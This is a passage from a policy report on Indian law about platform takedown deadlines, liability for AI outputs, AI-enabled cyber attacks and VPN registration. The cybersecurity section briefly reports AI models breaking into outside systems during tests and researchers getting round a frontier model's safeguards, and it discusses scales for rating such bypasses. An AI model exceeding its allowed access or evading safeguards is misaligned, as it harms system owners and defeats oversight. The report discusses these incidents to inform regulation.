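### Whether three hours is too short

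Critics objected to the three-hour deadline from the start. On the day it took effect, Bordoloi (2026) asked in *The 3-Hour Countdown* whether it was a masterstroke for online safety or the "death knell for digital freedom". The more careful objection is that nobody can judge in that time whether a post is unlawful, so platforms will rely on automated tools and delete satire and political comment along with the fakes.

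This conflates two different situations. When a platform receives a court order or official notice, a court or official has already decided that the material is unlawful. The platform only has to decide whether to comply or contest that decision, and three hours is too short to contest it. The danger is that officials make mistakes or abuse the power, and no one checks them in time. When a private person complains, the platform has to judge the material for itself within two hours. Nudity is usually easy to recognise, but impersonation is harder because a parody of a politician is also, in a sense, an impersonation.

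The quality of the official notices therefore matters more than the number of hours. The rules contain some safeguards, requiring each notice to give reasons and the official who sends it to have written authorisation. A police officer must be at least a Deputy Inspector General to send one. Human Rights Watch (2026) nevertheless criticised Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal through which many central agencies and state governments can send takedown notices, for having "little transparency and even fewer safeguards". It quoted the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, which complained that the system lacked hearings, independent committee review and public disclosure.

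Officials have also used section 79(3)(b) notices to get posts by journalists, activists and political parties removed, according to *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026). In October, *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by the digital rights group SFLC.in, described a crackdown on social media during protests that demanded the resignation of the Chief Election Commissioner. Both accounts are by critics, and neither is a study of deepfakes. MeitY justified the three-hour deadline partly by deepfakes, but it applies to all unlawful content, so it also gave officials a faster way to remove other kinds of it.

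A senior MeitY official answered some of this criticism by saying that the ministry was not issuing takedown orders, Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026) reported on 30 October. This may well be true, but it does not resolve the objection, because other authorities can send notices through the Sahyog portal. A cybercrime centre under the Home Ministry set up the portal, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026).

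X had challenged the notice system before the deadline changed. The Karnataka High Court dismissed its petition against Sahyog in September 2025, and X said it would appeal. Platforms had 36 hours to act under the system the judge considered, so the decision does not settle whether three hours is reasonable. Section 79 itself requires platforms to act "expeditiously" but sets no number of hours. A challenger could argue that a deadline too short for any legal advice goes beyond what Parliament meant by that word. The government could reply that acting expeditiously against a viral fake means acting within three hours.

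MeitY made a more useful concession at the start of December. It issued an advisory asking platforms to share takedown notices with affected users and tell them the alleged violation and the action taken, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). Users who know the alleged violation can at least contest it. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, and platforms currently risk little by ignoring it. That would change if MeitY brought into force its draft rule on compliance with advisories, which many of the same critics oppose.

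## Who is legally responsible for what an AI system produces

Indian law is fairly settled on libel posted to a social network. The author is liable, and the network is protected if it meets the conditions of safe harbour. A chatbot's answer has no author in that sense. The user typed a question, one company ran the service, another may have trained the model, and nobody read the answer before it appeared. The IT Act has no category for this, and MeitY cannot add one through its rules because Parliament defined "intermediary" and the limits of safe harbour in the Act itself.

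Even without safe harbour under section 79, a company is liable only if it has broken another law. Most criminal offences require intention or knowledge, which are hard to prove against a company whose software generated false information.

### The conditions applied to three cases

The most relevant conditions in section 79 are that the information comes from a third party and that the intermediary does not "initiate the transmission", "select the receiver" or "select or modify the information". The table applies these tests to a fake image on a social network, a chatbot's false accusation, and a clinic's app that runs on another firm's model.

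| Test | User posts an AI image | Chatbot accuses someone falsely | Clinic's app gives bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the information? | The user | The user supplied only the question | The patient supplied only the question |
| Who started the transmission? | The user | The user, by asking | The patient, by asking |
| Who chose the receiver? | The user, though the network's ranking affects who sees the image | The user, who gets the answer | The patient, who gets the answer |
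| Who selected the content? | The user, unless ranking counts as selection | The company's model | The developer's model, following the clinic's instructions |

A chatbot company can plausibly argue that the user started the exchange and chose who would receive the answer, but it will find it much harder to argue that the words came from someone else.

### An AI image on a social network

Suppose a man uses an AI app to make a fake nude picture of a colleague and posts it on Instagram. He is liable under the IT Act's ban on publishing sexually explicit material, and she can sue him. His use of AI doesn't change this. Meta, which owns Instagram, has safe harbour if it meets its duties on deepfakes, which include acting on her complaint within two hours.

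Lawyers disagree about whether a platform that ranks and promotes posts is still an intermediary. In August, Singh's *Govt vs Meta* (2026) reported that officials had asked whether Meta's recommendation systems and paid promotions made it a publisher. In September, Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported that the government was raising the question over advertisements. According to IAPP, MeitY had by then sent Meta a notice about paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material.

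The government's argument is much stronger for advertisements than for ranking. Meta takes money for advertisements and helps choose their audience. In *Google v DRS Logistics* (2023), the Delhi High Court treated Google as an active participant in its advertising business and said it could not rely on safe harbour if the advertisements infringed trade marks. But the IT Act expressly includes search engines as intermediaries, and search engines mainly rank other people's pages.

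The courts have not been consistent either. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* cites two Delhi High Court decisions, from 2016 and 2018, that distinguished passive intermediaries from active ones, which may lose their immunity. But in 2020, two judges of the same court said in *Amazon v Amway* that section 79 makes no such distinction.

Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* reports that MeitY is considering withdrawing safe harbour from platforms that use algorithms to rank, recommend or suppress content. The idea is at an early stage and would need Parliament's approval. This suggests that officials are not confident that platforms already lose safe harbour when they rank content, since there would be little need to change the law if they were.

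### A defamatory answer from a chatbot

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a named surgeon has ever been in trouble, and the chatbot invents a conviction for fraud. The patient did nothing wrong by asking, so the surgeon would have to sue the company that runs the chatbot. It is unclear under present law whether section 79 protects the company.

The company's best argument is that the Act's definition of an intermediary includes anyone who provides a service for an electronic record on another person's behalf. A chatbot drafts text for its user, so the company could compare itself to a firm that offers an online word processor. It could also cite *MySpace v Super Cassettes* (2016), in which the court held that automated changes to a video's format did not count as modifying its content. But the chatbot in this example made up the conviction, which goes beyond changing the format of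 existing content.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, argue that a company can start, select and shape an answer through its choice of training data, model design and filters. The point about filters is weak because the IT Rules require services to block some kinds of unlawful material, so a test that counted filters against a company would reward companies for not filtering. A simpler argument is that no third party ever said the surgeon had a conviction, so the accusation cannot be third-party information.

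If the chatbot had instead quoted a newspaper's false report and linked to it, it would have acted much like a search engine. A chatbot can quote others and make its own statements in a single answer. The Act defines an intermediary by reference to "any particular electronic records" rather than by type of company, so a court might find the company protected for one sentence but not the next.

Even without safe harbour, the surgeon would still have to prove defamation. Someone other than the surgeon must have seen the accusation, and if only one patient did, the damages might be small. The company would cite its warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, but that probably wouldn't be a full defence, since companies also sell chatbots as sources of information. The surgeon would have a much stronger case if the chatbot repeated the accusation after he had complained.

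Britain, like India, is leaving this to the courts. In March 2026, a minister told a member of Parliament who had asked about defamation by autonomous bots that the country had "well established defamation laws" and was watching how the case law developed, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Calcutta High Court's order on ChatGPT

An Indian court has considered whether ChatGPT is an intermediary, in a case brought by IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses. IndiaMart sued OpenAI in December 2025 because ChatGPT left out its listings. OpenAI said it withheld them because the US Trade Representative had put IndiaMart on a list of "notorious markets" associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMart objected that ChatGPT still showed links to other marketplaces on the list, such as Taobao and Shopee.

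On 20 May 2026 Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to display the links before trial. He found that IndiaMart had no legal right to appear on a private company's platform, according to *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), a note by the law firm JSA. He also observed that IndiaMart had itself blocked ChatGPT from collecting pages on its site.

The judge then contrasted ChatGPT with a search engine, which works like a directory. ChatGPT writes its own response, which made it "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary". He provisionally classed it as an *originator*, the Act's term for a person who sends or generates an electronic message. SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* reports that he called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial, when the court can hear technical experts.

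The order is weak authority for calling ChatGPT an originator, because IndiaMart would have lost however the judge classified it. JSA advises treating the order only as an early signal. The definition of an originator, which JSA reproduces, also raises two problems. It excludes intermediaries, so a court must first decide whether ChatGPT is one. It also includes anyone who "causes" a message to be generated, which describes the user at least as well as OpenAI.

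If other courts adopt the judge's view, a company found not to be an intermediary for the images its model makes would lose safe harbour but also escape the duties to label those images and block unlawful ones, because the February rules on synthetic media bind only intermediaries. Those are India's only binding rules written for AI, so a ruling that looks strict on AI companies could exempt image generators from them, which MeitY may not want. MeitY could not close this gap by amending the rules, because clause (zg) lets it write guidelines only for intermediaries, and this is a better reason for a new statute than the age of the IT Act.

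Justice Kapur also wanted liability addressed through legislation and "not only through Government Advisories". He asked for a law dividing it between developers and users "in proportion to their control and participation" in the system.

### The minister's reply to Parliament

Manish Tewari, the member for Chandigarh, asked the government his question about chatbots two months after the Calcutta order. He also asked whether it would issue guidelines distinguishing systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own.

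In a written answer on 29 July, Jitin Prasada said that whether an AI system is an intermediary and can claim safe harbour "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, according to the text quoted in both *AI Safe Harbour Rules* and Outlook India. He did not promise guidelines, but said that the government was consulting interested groups and that any legislation, if necessary, would go through the usual procedures.

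Prasada's reply is legally defensible, because the answer under the Act does depend on the particular record and what the company did with it. But the reply gives a chatbot company almost no guidance. Tewari had offered a usable distinction between finding content and generating it, which Prasada neither accepted nor rejected. The quoted text also doesn't mention the Calcutta order, which had relied on much the same distinction.

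### A service built on another firm's model

Suppose a chain of clinics adds a chatbot to its app, built on a model rented from a foreign developer, and the chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a drug. The chain is the easiest company to sue. If the patient paid for her care, she can rely on her contract and on consumer law, and she can also claim negligence.

The clinic could argue that the advice was third-party information because the developer's model wrote it. This argument is unlikely to succeed, because an intermediary handles a record on behalf of someone else, while the clinic was advising its own patient through its own app.

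The developer's liability is more open to dispute. The patient has no contract with the developer, and to prove negligence she would have to show what went wrong. The fault might lie in the model, in the clinic's instructions to it or in an outdated list of drugs that the clinic supplied. The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 allows claims against the maker of a defective product, but it defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", which does not describe a model running on a server abroad well.

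The developer might also claim safe harbour by arguing that it processed the patient's question on the clinic's behalf, much as a cloud company stores a customer's files. This argument is stronger than it would be for a chatbot the developer offered directly to the public, although the developer's model still generated the answer.

The clinic could try to recover its losses from the developer, but developers' standard terms often limit their liability. Current law therefore puts most of the risk on the company that probably knows least about how the model works.

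### MeitY and X over Grok

MeitY faced these questions in practice at the start of 2026, when X users were making sexualised images of women with Grok, X's built-in chatbot. The ministry had called in X's Indian executives on 31 December over Grok's image-editing tool, which officials feared would be used to harass people, including politicians. The executives showed officials how the tool worked, but the meeting ended without a resolution, according to Storyboard18's *India issues formal notice to X over alleged misuse of Grok AI* (2026). Complaints multiplied over the next two days.

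On 2 January MeitY sent X a formal notice and gave it 72 hours to report what it had done. MeitY told X to stop the creation and spread of unlawful material, suspend or delete offenders' accounts, and audit how Grok processes prompts and generates images (Sinha, 2026, *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*). LiveLaw reported that MeitY also warned X it could lose safe harbour. The Wire quoted a further threat of "strict legal consequences" for the platform, its responsible officers and users who broke the law.

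X argued that users' prompts had produced most of the objectionable content. That is a good reason to hold those users responsible, but it is a weak defence for X. An artist who draws an unlawful picture for a customer is still responsible for it, and X had chosen which requests its tool would fulfil.

MeitY gave X two more days and received a long reply on 7 January. Officials found that it lacked detail on what X had removed and how it would prevent a repeat. A few days later, government sources said X had admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts (Sam, 2026, *Elon Musk's X 'Admits' Mistake Over Grok Obscenity*). X also promised stronger safeguards.

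The ministry got results in under two weeks without going to court. But the posts and accounts concern X's role as a host, where section 79 plainly applies. In its notice, the ministry also treated generating the images as a failure of due diligence, which assumes that X was an intermediary for images its own chatbot had produced. No court tested that assumption. Supreme Court Observer points out that a ruling would have set a precedent for other generative AI tools, while dealing with X directly left the ministry more flexible.

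The Internet Freedom Foundation thought the dispute showed the need for targeted legislation. It argued that MeitY had no power under the IT Act or the IT Rules to issue general directions or advisories. It wanted compulsory *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and a regulator that could order a company to delete a dangerous model. Testing image tools before release would have been more useful here than deleting posts afterwards, because many people had already seen the pictures.

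### WhatsApp's usernames and approval before launch

MeitY put similar pressure on WhatsApp over its optional usernames, this time before the feature had launched. In its notices, it cited impersonation, phishing and "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as police officers and tell victims they are under arrest. On 9 July Krishnan said the government was still waiting for replies from WhatsApp and other platforms, IAPP reported.

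Critics were largely right that the ministry was using safe harbour to approve products. Until a feature launches, nobody can use it to send anything, so the platform has nothing to be liable for. MeitY could fairly reply that the IT Rules already require platforms to act against impersonation, and that a warning is kinder than a lawsuit after people have lost their savings. But a warning leaves the decision to the company, whereas asking it to delay a launch while threatening its legal protection comes close to a licensing system that Parliament never created.

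In August a parliamentary committee made the same threat, warning that Meta could lose safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the company's brief removal of one of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Section 79 does not require apologies, and a committee cannot withdraw the protection, because a court decides whether a company has it when a case arises. The threat still puts some pressure on a large platform, which cannot know how courts would rule in thousands of possible cases.

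MeitY may yet formalise this kind of pressure. Its draft rule on advisories would also cover the ministry's clarifications, standard operating procedures and codes of practice, Hindustan Times reported. The ministry called the package "clarificatory and procedural", according to Mondaq. Officials are also considering whether platforms should give advance notice of major product changes, the Free Press Journal reported. A published notice requirement would at least be more predictable than the treatment WhatsApp received, but it would need to define "major" carefully for AI companies, which change their models every few months.

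### What a statute could choose

An AI law could settle which companies are intermediaries for which outputs. It would also have to decide who pays when a system causes harm. The examples of the clinic and the surgeon show how the main options differ.

Liability for fault would change the law least. The patient would win if she proved that the clinic or the developer had not taken reasonable care, so companies that test their systems properly would be less likely to be held liable than those that don't. But she could rarely prove it, because the companies hold the test results and the records of what the model did, and even their engineers may be unable to explain a particular wrong answer. Parliament could reduce this problem by making companies keep those records and letting a court presume fault if they fail to produce them.

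Under strict liability, a person would need to prove only that an AI system had harmed them. India already applies a severe version of this rule to dangerous industries. In 1986, after a gas leak at a Delhi factory, the Supreme Court held that such a business must pay for the harm from an accident however careful it was. But chatbots make mistakes far more often than factories leak gas, and no amount of care prevents all of them. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions a day and defamed someone once in every 10 million, its owner would face ten possible claims a day. The owner would probably stop the chatbot from answering questions about medicine or named people, including the many it gets right. Strict liability makes more sense for an AI agent that moves money or a system that controls a machine, where losses are easier to measure and insure.

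Duties graded by role would come closest to what Justice Kapur asked for. The developer would have to test the model and disclose its known weaknesses, the clinic would have to check that it was safe for patients, and users would be liable for deliberate misuse. The strongest objection is that many failures arise from a combination of the model and how a business has set it up, so each company would blame the other, perhaps for years, while the patient waited for compensation. The law could let her recover everything from the clinic and leave the clinic to pursue the developer. That would be hard on small Indian firms that rely on a large supplier, unless the Act also overrode contract terms that shield a developer from liability for its own breach. Even so, graded duties, with fault as the test and a duty to disclose records, look like the best of these options for most harms.

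Parliament could instead create a new safe harbour for developers who test their models, publish the results and correct errors that people report. Manish Mohta, the founder of Learningspiral.ai, told Outlook Business that the original safe harbour was meant "to encourage innovation". A similar protection would give developers some certainty. But when section 79 protects a social network, the victim can still sue the person who wrote the post. The surgeon has nobody else to sue, so immunity for the developer would leave him with no remedy.

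A narrower version would protect the developer only until it learned of the false accusation and had a reasonable time to stop it. The surgeon would get a correction but no compensation for the harm already done. Correcting a model is harder than deleting a post, because a developer can't find a sentence in the model and remove it. In 2024 users found that ChatGPT refused to produce the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison. Blocking a name stops the libel, but also stops true answers about that person and anyone else with the same name.

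## What a law could do about AI-enabled cyber threats

A law on AI-enabled cyber attacks would have to work mainly through the companies that build AI models, the companies that sell other software, and the organisations that criminals attack. The attackers themselves are often anonymous and in another country, so a court can do much less for their victims than for someone defamed by a chatbot, where it can order the chatbot's owner to pay compensation.

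### The evidence from 2026

AI makes skilled work easier for attackers. In July, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that AI could help them exploit software flaws faster and write more convincing fraudulent messages in many languages, according to Webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026). Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first, so a new model's effect depends a good deal on who gets it and how quickly they act.

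In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to check their own code. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, disclosing and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

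Models have also broken into computers without any criminal involved. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. Heavier sentences for hackers would not have helped in these cases, but a rule on how developers run such tests might have.

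The best Indian evidence of AI-enabled attacks concerns ordinary theft. In November CERT-In warned of a campaign it called Crafty Falcon, in which attackers used AI tools to automate much of the work of breaking into financial firms and stealing money. Banks, other lenders and financial technology firms kept reporting successful intrusions, including some that had already taken corrective measures after earlier warnings, according to IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reported that the targets also included payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. CERT-In found that the attackers' tools were publicly available, so the attackers did not need Mythos.

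Nobody has good figures for how common such attacks are. IAPP noted in August that IBM had classified 26 per cent of malicious breaches in India as AI-generated. Victims seldom know what software an attacker used, so the figure is at best a rough estimate.

Reporters asked Krishnan on 3 July about a breach at Tata Electronics, but it should not be counted as evidence of AI-enabled threats, because no official is known to have said that AI played any part. A ransomware group, meaning criminals who steal or lock up data and demand money, had reportedly published details of Apple's suppliers and pictures of an unreleased iPhone. Krishnan confirmed that CERT-In had received a report and that the government was investigating, according to Deccan Chronicle. Ten days later, an IANS headline reported him as saying that the government had found no evidence of critical data loss. Neither statement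 links the breach to AI.

### India's response to Mythos

Indian authorities reacted to Mythos within weeks. By 24 April the Finance Minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, and Vaishnaw had met the country's banks. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented and told the banks to report suspicious activity to CERT-In immediately, according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). Two days later CERT-In warned in a high-severity advisory that frontier models could carry out multi-stage attacks with minimal human intervention, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). In May it published *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, a guide for organisations on protecting their systems.

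The RBI was more demanding. Its advisory told banks to strengthen their systems against AI-assisted attacks and limit their own use of AI, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026). Kawale and Panda (2026), in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30*, reported that each institution had until the end of June to compare its defences with the new guidance, get board approval for the assessment and set a timetable for closing the gaps. A deputy governor said the RBI was "fully prepared". The intrusions that CERT-In described in November were in the same sector, where Indian regulators have the most power. The RBI's pressure might have prevented others, but a lack of legal authority can't be the main explanation for the ones that happened.

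Indian organisations also wanted Mythos for their own defence. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main instant payment system, and the technology industry body Nasscom both asked for access, according to The Paypers' *India tests banking and ID systems against Mythos AI threat*. Anthropic told Indian authorities that the US government would decide who got it, officials said in ThePrint's *Mythos risk prompts India to test for financial software flaws* (2026). In the meantime, CERT-In was having the national identity system, Aadhaar, and government login systems tested, while the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy, to look for flaws in their own products.

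A few Indian organisations got access to Mythos in June, when Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They numbered fewer than ten and included government agencies, according to sources in Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was due to join at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

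CERT-In does not seem to have been among them. On 13 July, Krishnan said the government was still negotiating and that CERT-In had set up a "war room" to practise with other models, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Officials estimated that these models had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, though it is unclear what that percentage measures.

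CERT-In had access to Mythos by 3 November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). Ministry sources promised to use it slowly, so that the cure would not be "worse than the problem". Caution is reasonable when an agency is about to give a foreign company's model the code behind government systems. But getting access had taken seven months, and Anthropic had forecast in June that other companies might begin to match Mythos from December.

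The government may ask sensitive sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That would protect secrets and reduce India's dependence on decisions in Washington. It would also leave defenders with weaker tools than some attackers, unless the rule let them use foreign models to test software in isolation.

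### Was the United States regulating frontier models?

Krishnan said in July that the United States was regulating access to some frontier models. This was broadly right, but the formal controls he seems to have had in mind had already ended.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same new model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier with strong safeguards, and had given Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, almost three weeks before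 IANS reported Krishnan's remark.

Washington kept considerable influence after that. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on its future models, and the department could reimpose the controls if the company did not. OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic was still consulting the government before giving Mythos 5 to partners abroad. "Regulating access" fairly describes all this, though much of it depended on the companies' agreement.

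The episode is weaker support for an Indian AI law than Krishnan suggested, because the United States had not passed one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on export-control law from 2018 and treated remote use of a model as an export, which contradicted its earlier advice to industry. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Critics have made the same complaint about MeitY's advisories. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

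The American order was meant to keep a powerful AI model away from foreigners, including Indians, so it is an odd template for a law to protect Indian hospitals and banks. It is a much better reason for India to negotiate reliable access before the next such order.

### What Indian law already provides

Indian law penalises hacking, whatever tools the hacker uses. Under section 43 of the IT Act, anyone who enters a computer or copies its data without the owner's permission may have to pay compensation. If they do so dishonestly or fraudulently, section 66 makes it a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₹5 lakh (500,000 rupees), or both. Section 75 extends the Act to people abroad who attack a computer in India.

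CERT-In's April 2022 directions require companies and government bodies to report a long list of cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. The list includes unauthorised access, data breaches and attacks on AI systems. Organisations must also keep 180 days of logs, the records that show who used a system and when. Those who don't comply can face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees), or both.

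CERT-In's six-hour reporting deadline is very short compared with the 72 hours European data protection law allows for a personal data breach. A report filed that quickly will often contain little more than the fact that something is wrong, and writing it takes people away from trying to stop the attack. But it lets CERT-In warn other likely targets the same day, which matters more as AI lets attackers move faster.

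Prasada's answer in July listed the measures the government had added. CERT-In ran an automated system for sharing warnings and used AI to check public-facing systems for flaws. In June it had issued guidelines that required technology providers to use AI-assisted security testing, monitor their products continuously and manage fixes, but Webindia123's report of his answer mentions no penalty for non-compliance. CERT-In also held ten exercises in June and July on attacks that use frontier AI, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. Health was one of the sectors included, but India has tens of thousands of hospitals, so only a small share of them can have taken part.

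### An attack on a hospital

Suppose that in December 2026 a criminal abroad uses a foreign company's model to break into a private hospital in Pune, copies its patients' records and locks the staff out of the originals.

| Time | Event | What Indian law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 pm | The developer sees that someone has used its model to get into the hospital's system, and closes the account | Arguably, a report to CERT-In by midnight |
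| Sunday, 2 am | Hospital staff find that they cannot open patients' records | A report to CERT-In by 8 am |
| Sunday, noon | The attacker demands money | Nothing more from the hospital; the attacker has added extortion to his offences |
| A week later | The hospital learns that he copied the records | No general duty to tell patients until May 2027 |

The attacker has plainly broken section 66, and his use of AI doesn't affect his defence. Prosecutors might add more serious charges, such as cyber-terrorism, which can carry life imprisonment. Police included that offence in the case they opened after an attack disabled servers at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, a leading government hospital in Delhi, in November 2022. But it usually requires intent to threaten the country or terrorise people, and most criminals want money. A new AI offence would add little, and the police would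 still have to identify the attacker and persuade another government to hand him over.

The hospital must report on time and have its logs ready. If it was negligent in protecting medical records, it must also compensate patients for resulting losses under section 43A of the IT Act. Once the data protection Act takes full effect in May 2027, the hospital would have to inform the Data Protection Board and every affected patient, and it could face a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) if it had not taken reasonable precautions.

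The developer has far fewer duties. No Indian law requires it to test its model for hacking ability before release. It would be guilty of assisting the attacker only if it had done so intentionally. A hospital that sued it for negligence would have to show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the attacker.

Its duty to report is less clear. The 2022 directions apply to any company that notices a listed incident, and the list includes unauthorised access. That supports the ministry sources who said in September that companies already had to report incidents involving AI agents. But the directions do not require a developer to look for misuse. A company that watches its users closely may therefore have to report the attack by midnight, but it would have no such duty if it never checked and so never noticed.

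### What a statute could add

A clear reporting duty for developers would be the most useful addition. In the example, a warning on Friday night would have given the hospital more than a day to disconnect its records before it lost access to them. The duty should include some monitoring for misuse, or it would reward companies that do none. It should also cover break-ins by models during the developer's own tests. Developers see many suspicious requests that lead nowhere, and CERT-In couldn't follow up all of them. The law would therefore need a fairly high threshold for reporting, such as good evidence that someone had entered a system or chosen a target.

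CERT-In might be able to do most of this without Parliament by adding misuse of AI models to its 2022 list. A statute could go further by protecting companies that report promptly and by raising the maximum fine, which is now negligible for a large developer. It could also cover dangerous model behaviour that did not lead to a cyber incident. In October, the telecom regulator proposed that operators report serious AI incidents to it, according to Free Press Journal, but that would cover the networks that use AI and not the companies that build it.

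Requiring tests before release does need a statute, but Fable 5 shows how much a simple duty to test would leave unresolved. According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others helped test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release. Someone still found a way round them within days. The Commerce Department and Anthropic then disagreed about how serious this was. The department cut off every foreigner's access to the model, while Anthropic found that weaker models already on sale could identify the same flaws.

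A law would have to specify which test results should stop a release. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging ways to get around a model's safeguards. It would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover it. These measures are sensible, but all four companies have a commercial interest in where the threshold for stopping a release is set, so a regulator should not simply adopt theirs.

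The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the obvious body to judge the results. It does research and develops tools and standards for evaluating AI, according to IAPP, but has no reported power to make a developer hand over a model or a test result. Parliament could give it that power and leave incidents to CERT-In, which has experience handling them. The institute would also need far more money.

Even with a larger budget, the institute could add more by testing in Indian languages than by repeating what American and British testers have done. Prasada warned about convincing fraud in many languages, and safeguards that work in English may well be weaker in Marathi or Tamil. Few foreign testers are likely to check this thoroughly. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing. India could ask for a similar agreement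 without waiting for a law.

A statute could do less to improve defenders' access, since no Indian law can make the US government approve an export, but it could remove some obstacles at home. Financial technology firms that wanted to use Mythos worried about rules on keeping data in India and about exposing the design of their systems, according to Kawale and Panda. Parliament could set terms for a secure testing centre that hospitals and small lenders could share. It could also protect researchers who find a flaw in someone else's system and report it in good faith, for whom section 43 currently makes no exception.

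### Criminals and developers beyond reach

Critics can fairly object that criminals will ignore such duties and that the most important developers are foreign. Crafty Falcon is strong evidence for the objection, because its attackers used tools that anyone could get. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot close an attacker's account or see what the attacker is doing. In that case, a reporting duty would produce no warning, and no Indian authority could recall the copies.

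The objection is weaker for models that stay on a company's own servers. The developer can refuse a criminal's requests and keep a record of them, so a legal duty on the developer can work even though the criminal ignores the law. Many attackers would switch to a less capable model without these controls, but that would still slow some of them down and give defenders time to fix flaws. How much time is uncertain, though Anthropic's forecast suggests months rather than years.

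Ministry sources seemed doubtful about strict general rules in November, even as MeitY worked on a consultation paper. MeitY has since delayed the paper, citing advanced models. Free Press Journal reported that the sources preferred to let regulators be stricter in the sectors at greatest risk, because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". That is reasonable for banks and telecom networks, which have strong regulators. But hospitals have no national regulator with comparable powers, and many cannot afford a security team. A law that set basic security standards for hospitals, and paid for the poorer ones to meet those standards, would protect patients whether attackers used a frontier model or no AI at all.

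## Whether India can enforce rules on providers abroad: the example of VPNs

India already has rules for foreign VPN providers, and several of the largest have refused to follow them. Krishnan complained on 3 July that many VPN companies served India from other countries without registering, although "there is a system for VPNs to register", as Kumar quoted him. An AI law could face the same problem, because most of the developers it would need to reach are foreign.

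### What the 2022 directions require

CERT-In issued the rules behind this dispute on 28 April 2022, in the same document that tells organisations to report cyber incidents. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require VPN companies to keep seven kinds of information about each customer:

- a validated name
- the dates of the subscription
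- the IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) that the company allotted to the customer
- the email address, IP address and time recorded at sign-up
- the customer's purpose in using the service
- a validated address and contact numbers
- the "ownership pattern", meaning whether the customer is an individual, a company or something else

The company must keep all this for at least five years after the customer leaves. Data centres, cloud companies and firms that rent out virtual servers have the same duty.

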